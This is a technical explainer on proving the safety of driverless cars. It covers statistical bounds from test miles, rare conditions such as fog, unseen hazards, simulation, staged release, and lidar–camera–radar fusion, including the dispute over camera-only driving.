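A detector that finds every pedestrian in a test may still miss the next one. The test only puts an upper limit on how often the detector fails, and that limit depends on how many separate encounters the test contained. For rare conditions such as dense fog, the limit can be hundreds of times higher than one calculated from the total mileage.

### The rule of three

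Suppose a system fails in each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. The probability of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ ln(20)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 1%. The true rate may be far lower. It could also be higher, but then a run without failures would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. If the test includes one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and with two failures it rises to about 6.3/*n*.

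The trials have to be separate events. A detector that finds one pedestrian in 200 successive frames has passed closer to one trial than to 200. Engineers should therefore count encounters rather than frames, and define failure before the test. For the invented taxi service, a failure might be not detecting a pedestrian by the time the car is 58 metres away.

### Miles in total and miles in fog

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this calculation to road deaths. The US rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

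A fleet that does have fatal crashes needs many more test miles. If its true rate were 20% below the human rate, it would have to drive about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. More common events take fewer miles to test. Showing that a fleet matches the human rate of reported injuries takes 3.9 million miles without an injury, and showing that it matches the rate of reported crashes takes 1.6 million miles without a crash.

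Fleets have grown since then, and Waymo cited 100 million driverless miles in 2025. But it accumulated those miles on public roads, after deciding that the cars were fit to drive there. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, compares this with airliners. Regulators can see afterwards that most types had few accidents, but it is hard to know at certification whether a new type will have few accidents too.

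Weather makes the problem worse. If dense fog accounts for 0.5% of miles, a clean million miles includes only 5,000 in fog:

| Part of a clean million miles | Number | 95% upper bound on failures |
|---|---|---|
| All miles | 1,000,000 | 3 per million miles |
| Miles in dense fog | 5,000 | 6 per 10,000 miles |
| Pedestrians met in dense fog (invented) | 60 | 5 per 100 pedestrians |

The bound in fog is 200 times looser than the overall one. Even this may be optimistic, since the 5,000 miles might come from only 50 foggy mornings. If the car's performance depends mainly on that morning's fog, the test effectively contains 50 trials, and the car could still fail on 6% of foggy mornings.

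An average can also hide a bad record in fog. If human drivers crashed equally often in fog and in clear air, a car with a crash rate 20% lower than theirs in clear air could have a rate 40 times theirs in dense fog and still match them overall. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* therefore argues that developers must address concentrations of risk as well as the average.

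Engineers can tighten the bound on the failure rate in fog by driving there on purpose. Driving 100,000 foggy miles without a failure would lower the bound to 3 failures per 100,000 miles. They can then calculate the overall failure rate by multiplying the rate in each condition by that condition's share of use and adding the results. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) apply this formula to driving scenarios in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*. The shares are also estimates, and a foggy winter or a new service area changes them.

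### After a software update

These bounds apply only to the software version that drove the miles. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that every software update and every change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars drives about 22 million miles a year, so an update every four weeks leaves about 1.7 million miles per version. If the count restarts with each update, the bound never falls below about 1.8 failures per million miles, however many years the fleet drives. Adding up the miles of all versions assumes that no update made the car worse.

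Restarting the count is too strict for an update that changes only the passenger display, but it is reasonable for a retrained perception model. Because of underspecification, the new model can match the old one's held-out score and still do worse in fog. Engineers can check for this by running the new model on sensor data recorded during the old miles. Suppose the old model drove a million miles without a serious miss, and the new one adds no misses on a 100,000-mile sample of the recordings. The rule of three then limits new misses to 30 per million miles, ten times the old model's bound. Replaying the full million miles would reduce this to 3 per million. Adding the old model's bound of 3 gives a limit of 6 per million on the new model's total serious misses, with at least 90% confidence.

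Assessors can also use what they knew before the test. Zhao and colleagues describe conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some value. The method finds the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with that belief and the test results. This can justify a claim with fewer test miles, but the claim will be overconfident if the initial belief was.

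### Surprises that the test did not include

A test without failures in one city doesn't show how many kinds of hazard the test missed. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed an estimate for a similar problem while breaking German naval ciphers. Applied to hazards, the Good–Turing method estimates the probability that the next one will be of a new type as the share of hazards encountered so far whose type occurred exactly once.

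Suppose a test fleet drives 500,000 miles, logs 1,000 unusual encounters and sorts them into types, such as a loose dog or a mattress on the road:

| Times a type occurred | Number of types | Encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 40 | 40 |
| Twice | 15 | 30 |
| 3 to 10 times | 20 | 110 |
| More than 10 times | 12 | 820 |
| Total | 87 | 1,000 |

Of the 1,000 unusual encounters in the log, 40 were of a type that appeared only once. An encounter picked at random from the log therefore has a 40/1,000, or 4%, chance of being a type that appears nowhere else in it, and the next encounter should be new about as often. At one unusual encounter every 500 miles, the fleet should meet a new type about every 12,500 miles.

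The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* applies the same idea to fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs. It estimates the risk that remains when none of those inputs has exposed a vulnerability.

For driving, the estimate depends on how people define the types of encounter. Splitting "loose dog" into breeds would create more types that occur once and raise the estimate. The log also omits anything that both the detector and the staff missed. The estimate applies only to more driving of the same kind, so a log from Phoenix in summer is of little use for Detroit in winter. The estimate also doesn't measure danger, since a new type of encounter might be a harmless balloon or a flooded road.

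Koopman (2018) shows in *Software Risk and Autonomy* why fixing each new type of surprise as it appears might not work. In both of his examples, a car meets an unsafe surprise every million miles, and the developers test it for a billion miles and fix everything they find. The Good–Turing figures below follow from his assumptions but are not in his slides.

| | 100 types of surprise | 100,000 types of surprise |
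|---|---|---|
| Each type occurs once in | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during the test | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Share of types seen | Nearly all | 1% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | No known surprises left | 1.01 million |
| Good–Turing estimate of unseen types | About 0% | About 99% |

If there are 100,000 types of surprise, a billion miles of testing and 1,000 repairs barely improve the car. Developers could find out early whether there are few types or many by counting the surprises whose type has appeared only once. After 100 million miles and about 100 surprises, that count would be around 37 if there were 100 types in all, and nearly 100 if there were 100,000.

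Koopman puts a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" in his slides, the term for many individually rare events that together matter. His arithmetic also assumes that each repair removes only one type of surprise. If each repair removed ten types, for example because training on a fallen mattress also taught the model to avoid nine other kinds of debris, the same 1,000 repairs would remove 10% of the surprises, and the distance between surprises would rise to 1.11 million miles. The distance would rise further if the model generalised more broadly.

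Koopman has since become more pessimistic about repairs. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he notes that retraining may not correct even the known problem, and cites a 2026 report of a school district's failed attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects end-to-end learning is to blame but calls this speculation. He argues that by employing remote staff to help cars in situations they cannot handle, companies have in effect accepted that they cannot remove every surprise. Remote help works only if the car detects that it needs help.

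### Accuracy in a new place without labels

A developer entering a new city can collect thousands of images in a day, but labelling them takes much longer. Several methods try to estimate a model's accuracy from the unlabelled images. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose average thresholded confidence, which works like this (with invented figures):

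1. Run the classifier on 1,000 labelled images from familiar conditions. Suppose it gets 900 right.
2. Choose a confidence threshold that exactly 900 of the images exceed, whether or not they are the ones it got right. Suppose this is 0.62.
3. Run the classifier on 1,000 unlabelled images from the new city. If 730 exceed 0.62, the predicted accuracy is 73%.

Garg and colleagues report that their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, in tests that included simulated corruptions and new versions of old datasets. If an earlier method was wrong by 8 percentage points, theirs would be wrong by 2 to 4.

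The method relies on confidence falling when accuracy does. The US Air Force's missile-recognition program reportedly stayed confident when it was mostly wrong, so thresholding its confidence scores would probably have hidden the failure. The estimate also leaves out any pedestrian an object detector misses.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) instead compares several neural networks. The share of images on which two networks give the same answer requires no labels, so engineers can measure it both at home and in the new city. If they plot home agreement against new-city agreement for many pairs of networks and the points form a straight line, accuracy tends to follow nearly the same line. Suppose pairs that agree on 90% of images at home agree on 70% in the new city, and pairs that agree on 95% at home agree on 80% there. A network with a home accuracy of 92% should then get about 74% in the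 new city. (The actual method first transforms the percentages to the probit scale.)

The paper reports that this method beat existing ones. Engineers can partly check whether the method applies by seeing whether the agreement points form a line, and they should not use it if the points don't. But the paper does not claim that the pattern is universal, and networks that share a shortcut can agree on the same wrong answer.

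No method can avoid this kind of risk entirely. Garg and colleagues prove that unlabelled data cannot determine accuracy without an assumption about what has changed. An invented example shows why. In poor light, a camera records upright objects as either wide or narrow blurs, and a classifier calls every wide blur a pedestrian and every narrow one a post. At home, the objects are half pedestrians and half posts:

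| Per 100 objects at home | Wide blur | Narrow blur |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 45 | 5 |
| Posts | 15 | 35 |

In its home city, a classifier that labels wide blurs as pedestrians and narrow blurs as posts is right 80% of the time. In a new city, 84 of every 100 blurs are wide. If the mix of objects behind each kind of blur is the same as at home, 75% of the wide blurs are pedestrians and 87.5% of the narrow ones are posts, so accuracy is 77%. But the extra wide blurs could also appear because 90% of the objects are now pedestrians, while pedestrians and posts each produce wide blurs as often as before. Pedestrians then account for 81 of the 84 wide blurs and posts for 3, and accuracy is 88%. The images are identical in both cases, so they aren't enough to determine which figure is right. If the wide blurs were all a local style of bollard, the classifier would mislabel every one, and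 accuracy could not exceed 16%.

Labelling a random sample of 400 images would give the accuracy to within about 4 percentage points and separate these explanations. Accuracy estimates from unlabelled data are more useful for deciding which cities or weather to label first. A low estimate is also a good reason to delay a launch, although a high one is weak evidence that the launch would be safe.

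### Simulating rare conditions

Engineers can simulate rare conditions such as fog as often as they like, but concentrating on them doesn't always expose more faults. Suppose they divide the operating conditions into 100 scenarios and have time for 1,000 tests. A fault occurs only when pedestrians cross at night in fog, a scenario that makes up 0.1% of driving, and it causes a failure in 10% of those cases. By the formulas that Zhao and colleagues use, 1,000 tests drawn at random from ordinary driving have about a 10% chance of exposing the fault, while ten tests of each scenario have a 65% chance. If the fault instead affects a scenario that makes up 20% of driving and causes a failure 1% of the time, random tests have an 86% chance of exposing it, and ten tests of each scenario have only a 10% chance.

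The number of faults found is also a poor measure of progress. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of faults were so rare that each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing hundreds of those could improve safety less than fixing one common fault.

Importance sampling lets engineers test rare conditions heavily and still estimate the failure rate in ordinary use. They give each failed run a weight, which is the condition's probability in real driving divided by its probability in the test:

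failure rate ≈ (sum of the weights of failed runs) / (number of runs)

If dense fog makes up 0.5% of real driving and 50% of the simulated runs, each fog run has a weight of 0.01. If 10,000 runs produce 50 failures, all in fog, the estimated rate is 50 × 0.01 / 10,000, or 5 failures per 100,000 runs. If the simulation included fog only as often as real driving does, it would take about a million runs to produce 50 failures.

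The estimate is only as accurate as the figures used to calculate it. If fog actually makes up 1% of driving, the true failure rate is twice the estimate. If real fog causes three times as many failures as the simulator's fog, the true rate is three times the estimate, and more runs will make the estimate more precise without correcting it. *S2R-Bench* reports a gap between camera scores in real and simulated fog that makes an error that large plausible.

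Failure estimates also depend on the density of the simulated fog. *Development of An Effective Corruption-Related Scenario-Based Testing Approach for Robustness Verification* (2023) lowered simulated visibility from 200 metres to 20. A detector's average precision fell by 69% on city streets and 49% on highways, with the steepest drop between 50 and 20 metres. A simulator with the right amount of fog overall but too little of the densest kind would therefore underestimate failures. Simulators also cannot yet fully reproduce raindrops on a windscreen, according to the same paper. Engineers can learn a model of sensor errors from recordings, as *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* proposes, but recordings from dry days do not contain the errors caused by a wet lens.

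Zhao and colleagues suggest checking a simulator against a limited set of real drives. In their example, a car has 17 near-misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two rates are within 2 percentage points of each other, but the data support only 83% confidence. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises this to 91%. After engineers improve the simulator, it records 58 near-misses in 2,000 runs and just meets the requirement. A final 50,000 simulated runs then give a near-miss rate of 2.7% to 3.0%.

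That narrow range applies only to the simulator. The 500 real scenarios alone are consistent with a rate anywhere from about 1.8% to 5%, and more simulated runs cannot narrow that range unless engineers have other reasons to trust the simulator. The check is almost uninformative when failures are rarer. If neither the road test nor the simulation produces a crash, the two appear to agree, but 500 road scenarios without a crash are still consistent with a crash rate of 0.6%. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat a failed check as a useful warning, and say that a pass must be combined with evidence about the simulator's physics and how well its developers built it.

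### Staged release

No test before release can establish a very low failure rate, so developers usually expand deployment in stages. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies for this reason, along with rules that regulators revise as evidence arrives. The stages below are typical. The first two mileages are invented, and the others are the distances needed to match the US human rates for 2013.

| Stage | What it measures | Clean miles | 95% upper bound |
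|---|---|---|---|
| A person drives while the software runs without control | Missed and false objects | 100,000 | 30 serious misses per million miles |
| The software drives with a safety driver | Interventions and needless braking | 1 million | 3 dangerous errors per million miles |
| Empty driverless cars in a small area | Crashes, unsafe stops, requests for remote help | 1.6 million | 1.9 crashes per million miles |
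| Passengers in the same area | Injuries | 3.9 million | 0.77 injuries per million miles |
| More cars, cities and weather | Deaths and rare failures | 275 million | 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles |

Each stage limits how many people a failure can hurt before the next stage begins. But miles from earlier stages count toward the failure estimate only if the software and conditions stay much the same. A service that starts driving in fog at the last stage has no earlier miles in fog to estimate from.

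The safety driver also complicates the measurements. When the driver intervenes, engineers have to work out, often by simulation, whether the car would otherwise have crashed. The driver may also react too late. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, Koopman argued that immature technology should be expected to fail, so developers have to show that the driver is alert and has time to respond.

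A small pilot will usually miss a rare hazard. A hazard that occurs once every 10 million miles has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million-mile pilot, but a fleet driving 2 million miles a week would encounter it about every five weeks. By then the defect may be in every car, as it was in the Waymo flood recall. A staged rollout helps only if the developer acts on early signs, and Waymo had such signs in Phoenix before the San Antonio flood.

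The main objection to staged release is that it moves the test onto the public, including pedestrians and other drivers who, unlike passengers, did not choose to take part. Mcity (2019), a research centre at the University of Michigan, argued that prototype automated vehicles should pass minimum safety tests before using public roads, and developed a test that it hoped would become a voluntary standard. Such a test can exclude cars that fail in known conditions, but it cannot establish how a car will handle hazards that the test's designers left out.

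RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) sets out the case for releasing driverless cars earlier. They may improve faster with experience on the road and save more lives overall, although an early crash could provoke a backlash that stops the industry. The argument depends on the cars learning from their failures. If there are 100,000 kinds of surprise and each fix removes only one, the public takes the risk for almost no improvement.

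*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) accepts that finding enough unknown hazards before release may cost too much, and calls monitoring in the field essential. To limit the risk to the public, a developer can decide before each stage what failure rate will halt expansion, and exclude from the operating domain any condition in which the failure rate isn't adequately bounded. The hypothetical taxi service would then stay out of dense fog until it had driven enough miles in fog with a safety driver, even after a million miles without a failure in other weather.

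## Choosing and combining sensors

When the estimated failure rate is too high, engineers can add another sensor. How much this helps depends on how often the sensors miss the same object, and on whether the perception model can still use a working sensor after another has failed.

### Sensors that miss the same objects

Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 0.4% of objects in clear air and 30% in fog, and fog is present 2% of the time. (These figures are invented.) Each sensor's overall miss rate is then

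0.98 × 0.4% + 0.02 × 30% ≈ 1%

If the misses were independent, both sensors would miss 1% of 1% of objects, or 1 in 10,000. But fog weakens both at once. In fog they jointly miss 30% of 30%, or 9%, so the true rate is

0.98 × 0.004² + 0.02 × 0.3² ≈ 0.0018

or about 18 in 10,000, nearly all of them in fog. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the misses are independent within fog. A distant pedestrian in a dark coat is hard for both sensors to detect. If they missed exactly the same 30% of objects in fog, the figure would be about 60.

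A third sensor helps most if it fails for a different reason than the camera and lidar do. One that shared their weakness in fog would reduce the 18 joint misses to about 5. A radar that missed 5% of objects in all weather would reduce them to about 1, even though its average miss rate is five times either of theirs.

These figures also assume that the system reports an object whenever any sensor detects it. Under that rule, the system also reports every sensor's false detections, including radar's ghost targets. Requiring the camera and the lidar to agree would remove most false detections, but the system would then miss 1.8% of objects instead of 0.18%.

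### Early, feature-level and late fusion

A perception model can combine data from its sensors at different stages, and the stage affects what happens when one input goes bad. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) divides the designs into early, deep (or feature-level) and late fusion.

In early fusion, software projects each lidar point into the camera image and attaches the image features at that spot to the point. A pedestrian who returns no lidar points will be missing from the fused data, even if the camera has a clear view of him, because the software has no points to attach his features to. If the camera fails, the points remain but carry blank or misleading features. Early fusion also depends on precise alignment. If the camera turns by 1°, the match shifts by 0.7 metres at a distance of 40 metres.

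Feature-level fusion uses a separate network for each sensor to convert its data into features on a shared map, usually a view from above. Shared layers then combine these features. Either sensor could in principle supply enough information on its own, but a failed one still feeds zeros or noise into the shared layers, which may have learned to rely on good data from both.

Late fusion runs a complete detector on each sensor and merges the two lists of boxes, so if one sensor fails, the other's list is still intact. But each detector discards weak evidence before the merge. With a threshold of 0.65, both detectors discard a pedestrian who scores 0.5 on each sensor, although the two detections together might be convincing. Yu and colleagues add that engineers cannot easily train the whole system together and have to maintain more separate parts.

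The merge also requires confidence scores that are comparable across sensors. In *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a detector with separate output stages for lidar, camera and the two combined. When it chose the answer with the highest confidence score, its average precision on clean data was 33.4, compared with 70.3 for an ordinary version with a single output stage.

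### What happens when a sensor is removed

Park, Kim and colleagues also removed sensors from several feature-level fusion models on nuScenes data. The scores are average precision:

| Detector | Both sensors | No lidar | No cameras | Lidar covers only the front 120° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 68.5 | 0.2 | 58.8 | 22.0 |
| SparseFusion | 71.0 | 0.0 | 59.7 | 24.0 |
| CMT | 70.3 | 38.3 | 61.7 | 43.9 |
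| MoME | 71.2 | 42.5 | 63.6 | 50.6 |

Without lidar, BEVFusion and SparseFusion found almost nothing. DETR3D, a camera-only detector in the same comparison, scored 34.9, so the camera images still contained useful information. CMT and MoME kept more than half their scores because their developers had removed sensors at random during training.

A simple example shows how ordinary training creates this dependence. Suppose a model estimates an object's distance as *w*₁ times the lidar's measurement plus *w*₂ times the camera's, and the lidar is typically off by 0.1 metres and the camera by 1 metre. The most accurate weights are inversely proportional to the squared errors, or about 0.99 and 0.01. If the lidar fails and reports zero, the model places a car 40 metres away at 0.4 metres, although the camera alone would have been right to within about a metre. Training never penalises this error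 if the lidar always works in the training data.

Some designs make the dependence worse. In *BEVFusion*, Liang, Xie and colleagues (2022) point out that earlier models used lidar points to look up image features, so they could not detect anything without lidar. Their model, which is different from the BEVFusion in the table, processes camera images independently. After training with simulated lidar faults, it beat earlier models by 15.7 to 28.9 points under such faults. But when Park, Kim and colleagues ran the published code without lidar, it scored 0.0. They probably used a version trained only on working sensors. If so, an independent camera network still needs training with sensor faults to work without lidar.

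A partial sensor failure can also do this much damage. Yu and colleagues describe a rainy scene in which a white car returned a normal number of lidar points and the black car next to it returned almost none. To imitate this, they gave each object a 50% chance of losing all its points. TransFusion's average precision fell from 66.9 to 34.6, although the images were unchanged. In the later tests by Park, Kim and colleagues, BEVFusion's fell only from 68.5 to 63.2 under the same kind of fault, so some newer models make better use of the camera.

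A sensor can also repeat old data. When half the lidar frames were copies of the previous frame, TransFusion scored 33.4, almost exactly half its normal score. Training with missing sensors doesn't prepare a model for this, because each repeated frame looks normal. Checking when the sensor recorded each frame would catch the fault more reliably.

### Training with sensors dropped at random

In the distance example, suppose training removes the lidar from a third of the examples, the camera from another third, and neither from the rest. The average squared error is then lowest when each weight is about 2/3. With these weights, the model places the car at 27 metres with one sensor and 53 metres with both, so it is wrong every time. No fixed pair of weights can be right in all three cases, so the network has to detect which sensor is missing and change how it combines the data.

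Park, Kim and colleagues built MoME to do this separately for each possible object. A small network called a router examines the lidar and camera features near that object and chooses one of three output stages, which use lidar, camera or both. They trained the output stages first, then trained the router with sensors dropped in the proportions above. The router sent 92% of possible objects to the camera stage when they removed the lidar, and all possible objects to the lidar stage when they removed the cameras.

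In simulated fog, however, the router sent 99% to the stage that uses both sensors, compared with 94% on clean data. Using both may have been the right choice, but the result is no evidence that the router can recognise when a sensor is working badly, as opposed to missing.

Yu and colleagues propose a useful standard for fusion models. A model that loses one sensor should do no worse than a model designed for the remaining sensor alone. Without lidar, MoME beats the camera-only detector DETR3D, but its combined nuScenes score is 48.2, while the camera-only detectors SOLOFusion and Sparse4D reach about 54 on clean data. Those two also differ from MoME in other ways, but MoME does not clearly meet the standard.

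*MambaFusion* (2026) describes a model trained with a 15% chance of dropping a sensor. It kept 85.2% of its average precision without cameras and 67.3% without lidar, while MoME kept 89% and 60%. The paper says this preserves "essential safety margins", but average precision alone cannot show that.

Training on simulated faults can also raise a model's average score while making the most dangerous failure worse. Yu and colleagues retrained a fusion model called MVX-Net on seven kinds of fault, and its mean score under those faults rose from 38.4 to 40.9. Its score under camera faults rose from 44.3 to 49.1, but its score under lidar faults fell from 26.4 to 24.6, and its score on clean data fell slightly.

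### Weighting sensors by condition

Bad weather usually degrades sensors without disabling them, so a fusion model should adjust the weight it gives each one as conditions change. Much of the recent work on this combines lidar with 4D radar, which measures height as well as distance, speed and horizontal angle. This work often uses K-Radar, a South Korean dataset recorded in real bad weather.

Paek and Kong (2025), in *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space*, divide the ground into patches and let a network decide how much weight each sensor gets in each patch. They trained the model on all seven possible combinations of camera, lidar and radar. These are its average precision scores for cars:

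| Sensors in use | All conditions | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | 47.3 | 56.5 |
| Lidar | 73.0 | 54.5 |
| Lidar and radar | 77.3 | 65.4 |
| Camera, lidar and radar | 79.3 | 65.8 |
| All three, camera damaged | 77.6 | 65.4 |
| All three, lidar damaged | 58.9 | 58.2 |

In heavy snow, lidar and radar together scored about 9 points more than either did alone, so each probably found cars that the other missed. Scores are harder to compare across weather conditions. Radar scored only 40.7 in normal weather, so the cars in the snowy recordings were probably easier to detect, as in *S2R-Bench*.

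The camera adds little in this model, but Paek and Kong acknowledge that their camera network is weak. It uses one front camera and scored only 14.8 on its own. The table is therefore weak evidence of how well a system designed around cameras could work.

Adding a camera can make detection worse. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, sorted the K-Radar recordings by how much of the camera's view was blocked, then added a camera to two existing lidar and radar models. The detection score of one model, 3D-LRF, rose from 68.8 to 69.8 when the view was clear but fell from 38.8 to 25.4 when snow, rain or fog blocked it completely. The model received the same lidar and radar data with and without the camera, so the useless images caused the drop.

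One remedy for blocked cameras gives each part of the image a reliability *R* between 0 and 1 and multiplies the camera features there by 0.2 + 0.8*R*, so an area with zero reliability keeps a fifth of its influence. For training, people first labelled whole recordings as clear, partly blocked or fully blocked. The model learned to make camera features match the lidar and radar features in clear recordings and differ from them in fully blocked ones. The degree of match at each point was then used as a training label for a small network that estimates reliability from the image alone.

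With this weighting, 3D-LRF scored 72.2 with a clear view, 74.5 with a partly blocked one (up from 73.0 without a camera) and 38.4 with a fully blocked one. The last score is almost the same as without a camera, and a fully blocked image can't be expected to improve on that. The extra labels were essential, because both models did worse than with no weighting when they learned the weights only from their detection errors.

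*RAF* estimates reliability only for the camera. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Sadeghian, Hooshyaripour and colleagues, 2025) assigns a confidence score to both camera and lidar, and reports better results than earlier models under severe sensor faults. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) notes that many evaluations in this field use the same types of weather for training and testing. A model trained to rely less on a snow-covered camera may not handle dust correctly.

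### The dispute over camera-only driving

Tesla avoids these fusion problems by using cameras alone. According to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*, engineers agreed for nearly two decades that automated cars needed several types of sensor to cover each other's weaknesses, until Tesla broke with that view in 2016. The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber reports that the company began removing radar from its cars in 2021.

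Tesla's main argument is that people drive with their eyes and a brain, so a car with cameras and enough computing power should be able to drive too. This argument is stronger than it first appears, because many human crashes result from distraction, alcohol or speeding rather than poor eyesight. A computer with no better view of the road could therefore still be a safer driver.

According to DonanımHaber, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, also argued in 2025 that lidar and radar can reduce safety because their data conflict with the cameras'. The drop from 38.8 to 25.4 in *RAF* shows that an extra sensor can make a model worse. But better training removed almost all of the harm in the same experiment, so the result is a reason to test fusion carefully rather than to leave sensors out.

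Lidar and radar also make cars more expensive. In 2019 Musk called lidar "a fool's errand" and described such sensors as expensive and unnecessary (quoted in Fortune, 2025). At an invented price of $5,000 per car, lidar and radar would add $5 billion to the cost of a million cars. A cheaper car can sell in larger numbers, and more cars on the road record more rare events for training. The cost argument is weaker for taxis, because $5,000 spread over 300,000 miles is less than 2 cents a mile.

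Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, gave the opposing case in a talk in the summer of 2026. He accepted that human drivers prove eyes are enough to roughly match human performance. But he said that when a car has to be far safer than people, weak sensing produces a safety curve that "flattens out way too early", according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026). TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems* reports that he also described a Waymo that drove itself back to its depot after a branch caught in its wipers and blocked a camera. Waymo (2026) says that lidar and radar provide redundancy when a camera's view is limited.

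Dolgov's curve can be expressed as a sum of two kinds of error. Some misses happen because the model hasn't learned enough, and more training data can reduce them. Others happen because the sensors never received the information. Suppose the first kind starts at 100 misses per million objects and halves each time the training data double, while the second stays at 10 for cameras alone and 1 for cameras, lidar and radar:

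| Doublings of the training data | Cameras alone | All three sensors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 101 |
| 5 | 13.1 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 10.1 | 1.1 |

At the start the two systems are almost equally good, so early results can't settle the dispute. After ten doublings, the camera-only system misses about nine times as many objects. It can lower its minimum miss rate by slowing down or refusing to drive in fog, but then it provides less service.

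Musk has acknowledged, according to DonanımHaber, that detecting objects in low light is still one of the main obstacles to running Tesla's Robotaxi service later at night. This fits Dolgov's argument, but it doesn't prove that the cameras have reached a physical limit, because a better image sensor or more training at night might still solve the problem.

### Evidence that would separate the two positions

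The crash records often used to compare Waymo and Tesla cannot isolate the effect of their sensors. Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) credits Waymo with 220 million driverless miles. TechRadar, citing Electrek, gives Tesla 380,000. TechRadar also reports that Tesla's crash rate is three times that of human drivers, even with a monitor in the car, and that Waymo is "17 times safer", but it does not say which crashes either figure includes.

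Tesla's driverless mileage is too small to estimate its injury rate well. At the US human rate for 2013, 380,000 miles would produce an average of 0.3 reported injuries. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have a 75% chance of recording none, and a fleet three times as dangerous would still have a 42% chance.

The fleets also differ in their cities, software, remote support and years of development. Tesla's service in Austin has at times closed at 10 or 11 p.m., so its cameras have operated for fewer of the most difficult hours. Srikanth Thirumalai of Waymo told Fortune that no valid statistical comparison with another company's system is possible, because comparable safety measures don't exist. Lidar doesn't guarantee a good record. General Motors' Cruise used lidar and radar and still suspended its operations, and the Waymo in San Antonio detected the flood but drove into it.

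A fairer test would change only the sensors and keep the same car, roads and software team. Waymo could use the same recordings to train one detector on all its sensors and another on the camera images alone, then compare how many pedestrians each finds while the car still has room to stop. The camera detector would need its own training, because switching off the lidar in an existing model could cause a collapse like BEVFusion's, which wouldn't show how well a camera-only detector can perform. The test should also use objects placed at known positions, because labels drawn from lidar data would favour the detector that uses lidar.

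Repeating the comparison with more and more training data would test Dolgov's claim directly. If the camera detector stopped improving at night and in fog while the other detector did not, he would be right about the limit, at least for those cameras. If the gap kept shrinking, Musk's position would be much stronger. Tesla could run the same experiment by fitting lidar and radar to some of its cars, which would answer the objection that Waymo's cameras were never meant to work alone.

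## Training for conditions the data lack

A better sensor helps only if the model can use its data, and a model trained without examples of fog may fail in fog even when enough of the signal gets through. Developers can record data in the missing conditions, simulate those conditions, or start from a model trained on far more images. They can also clean up the images before detection or let the model adjust while it runs.

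### Recording and labelling more bad weather

The most direct remedy is to add labelled recordings of the missing condition to the training set. In *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025), Bosch researchers Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick compared this with cheaper substitutes. They used REIN, a model that assigns a class to every pixel of an image. They trained it on the clear images in ACDC, the street images described earlier, and then on clear images plus images of various kinds of bad weather. To score the results, they divided the number of pixels shared by the predicted and labelled areas for each class by the total number the two areas cover, then averaged over classes.

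| Training images | Fog | Rain | Night | Snow | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only | 83.5 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 77.0 | 78.6 |
| Clear, plus altered copies | 83.3 | 79.5 | 60.6 | 77.8 | 78.2 |
| Clear, plus altered copies and synthetic weather | 83.4 | 79.0 | 60.5 | 77.9 | 81.7 |
| Clear, plus real bad weather | 85.5 | 82.4 | 62.1 | 82.5 | 78.8 |

Training with real bad-weather images raised the average score over the four difficult conditions by 3.9 points, while training with altered copies raised it by 1.1. Adding synthetic weather to the altered copies helped only in clear conditions. The gain from real images may be smaller on other datasets, because the training and test images came from the same one. The real images also contained new streets and objects, so some of the gain may be due to variety rather than weather.

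A fleet records far more frames than people can label. Suppose it has a million frames, 0.5% of them in dense fog, and the developers can label only 10,000. A random sample would contain about 50 foggy frames, while a search by time, place and measured visibility could find all 5,000. Many of those will show an empty road, so the developers need a second criterion. They could choose frames where the detector reported objects with low confidence, but this would skip pedestrians it missed completely.

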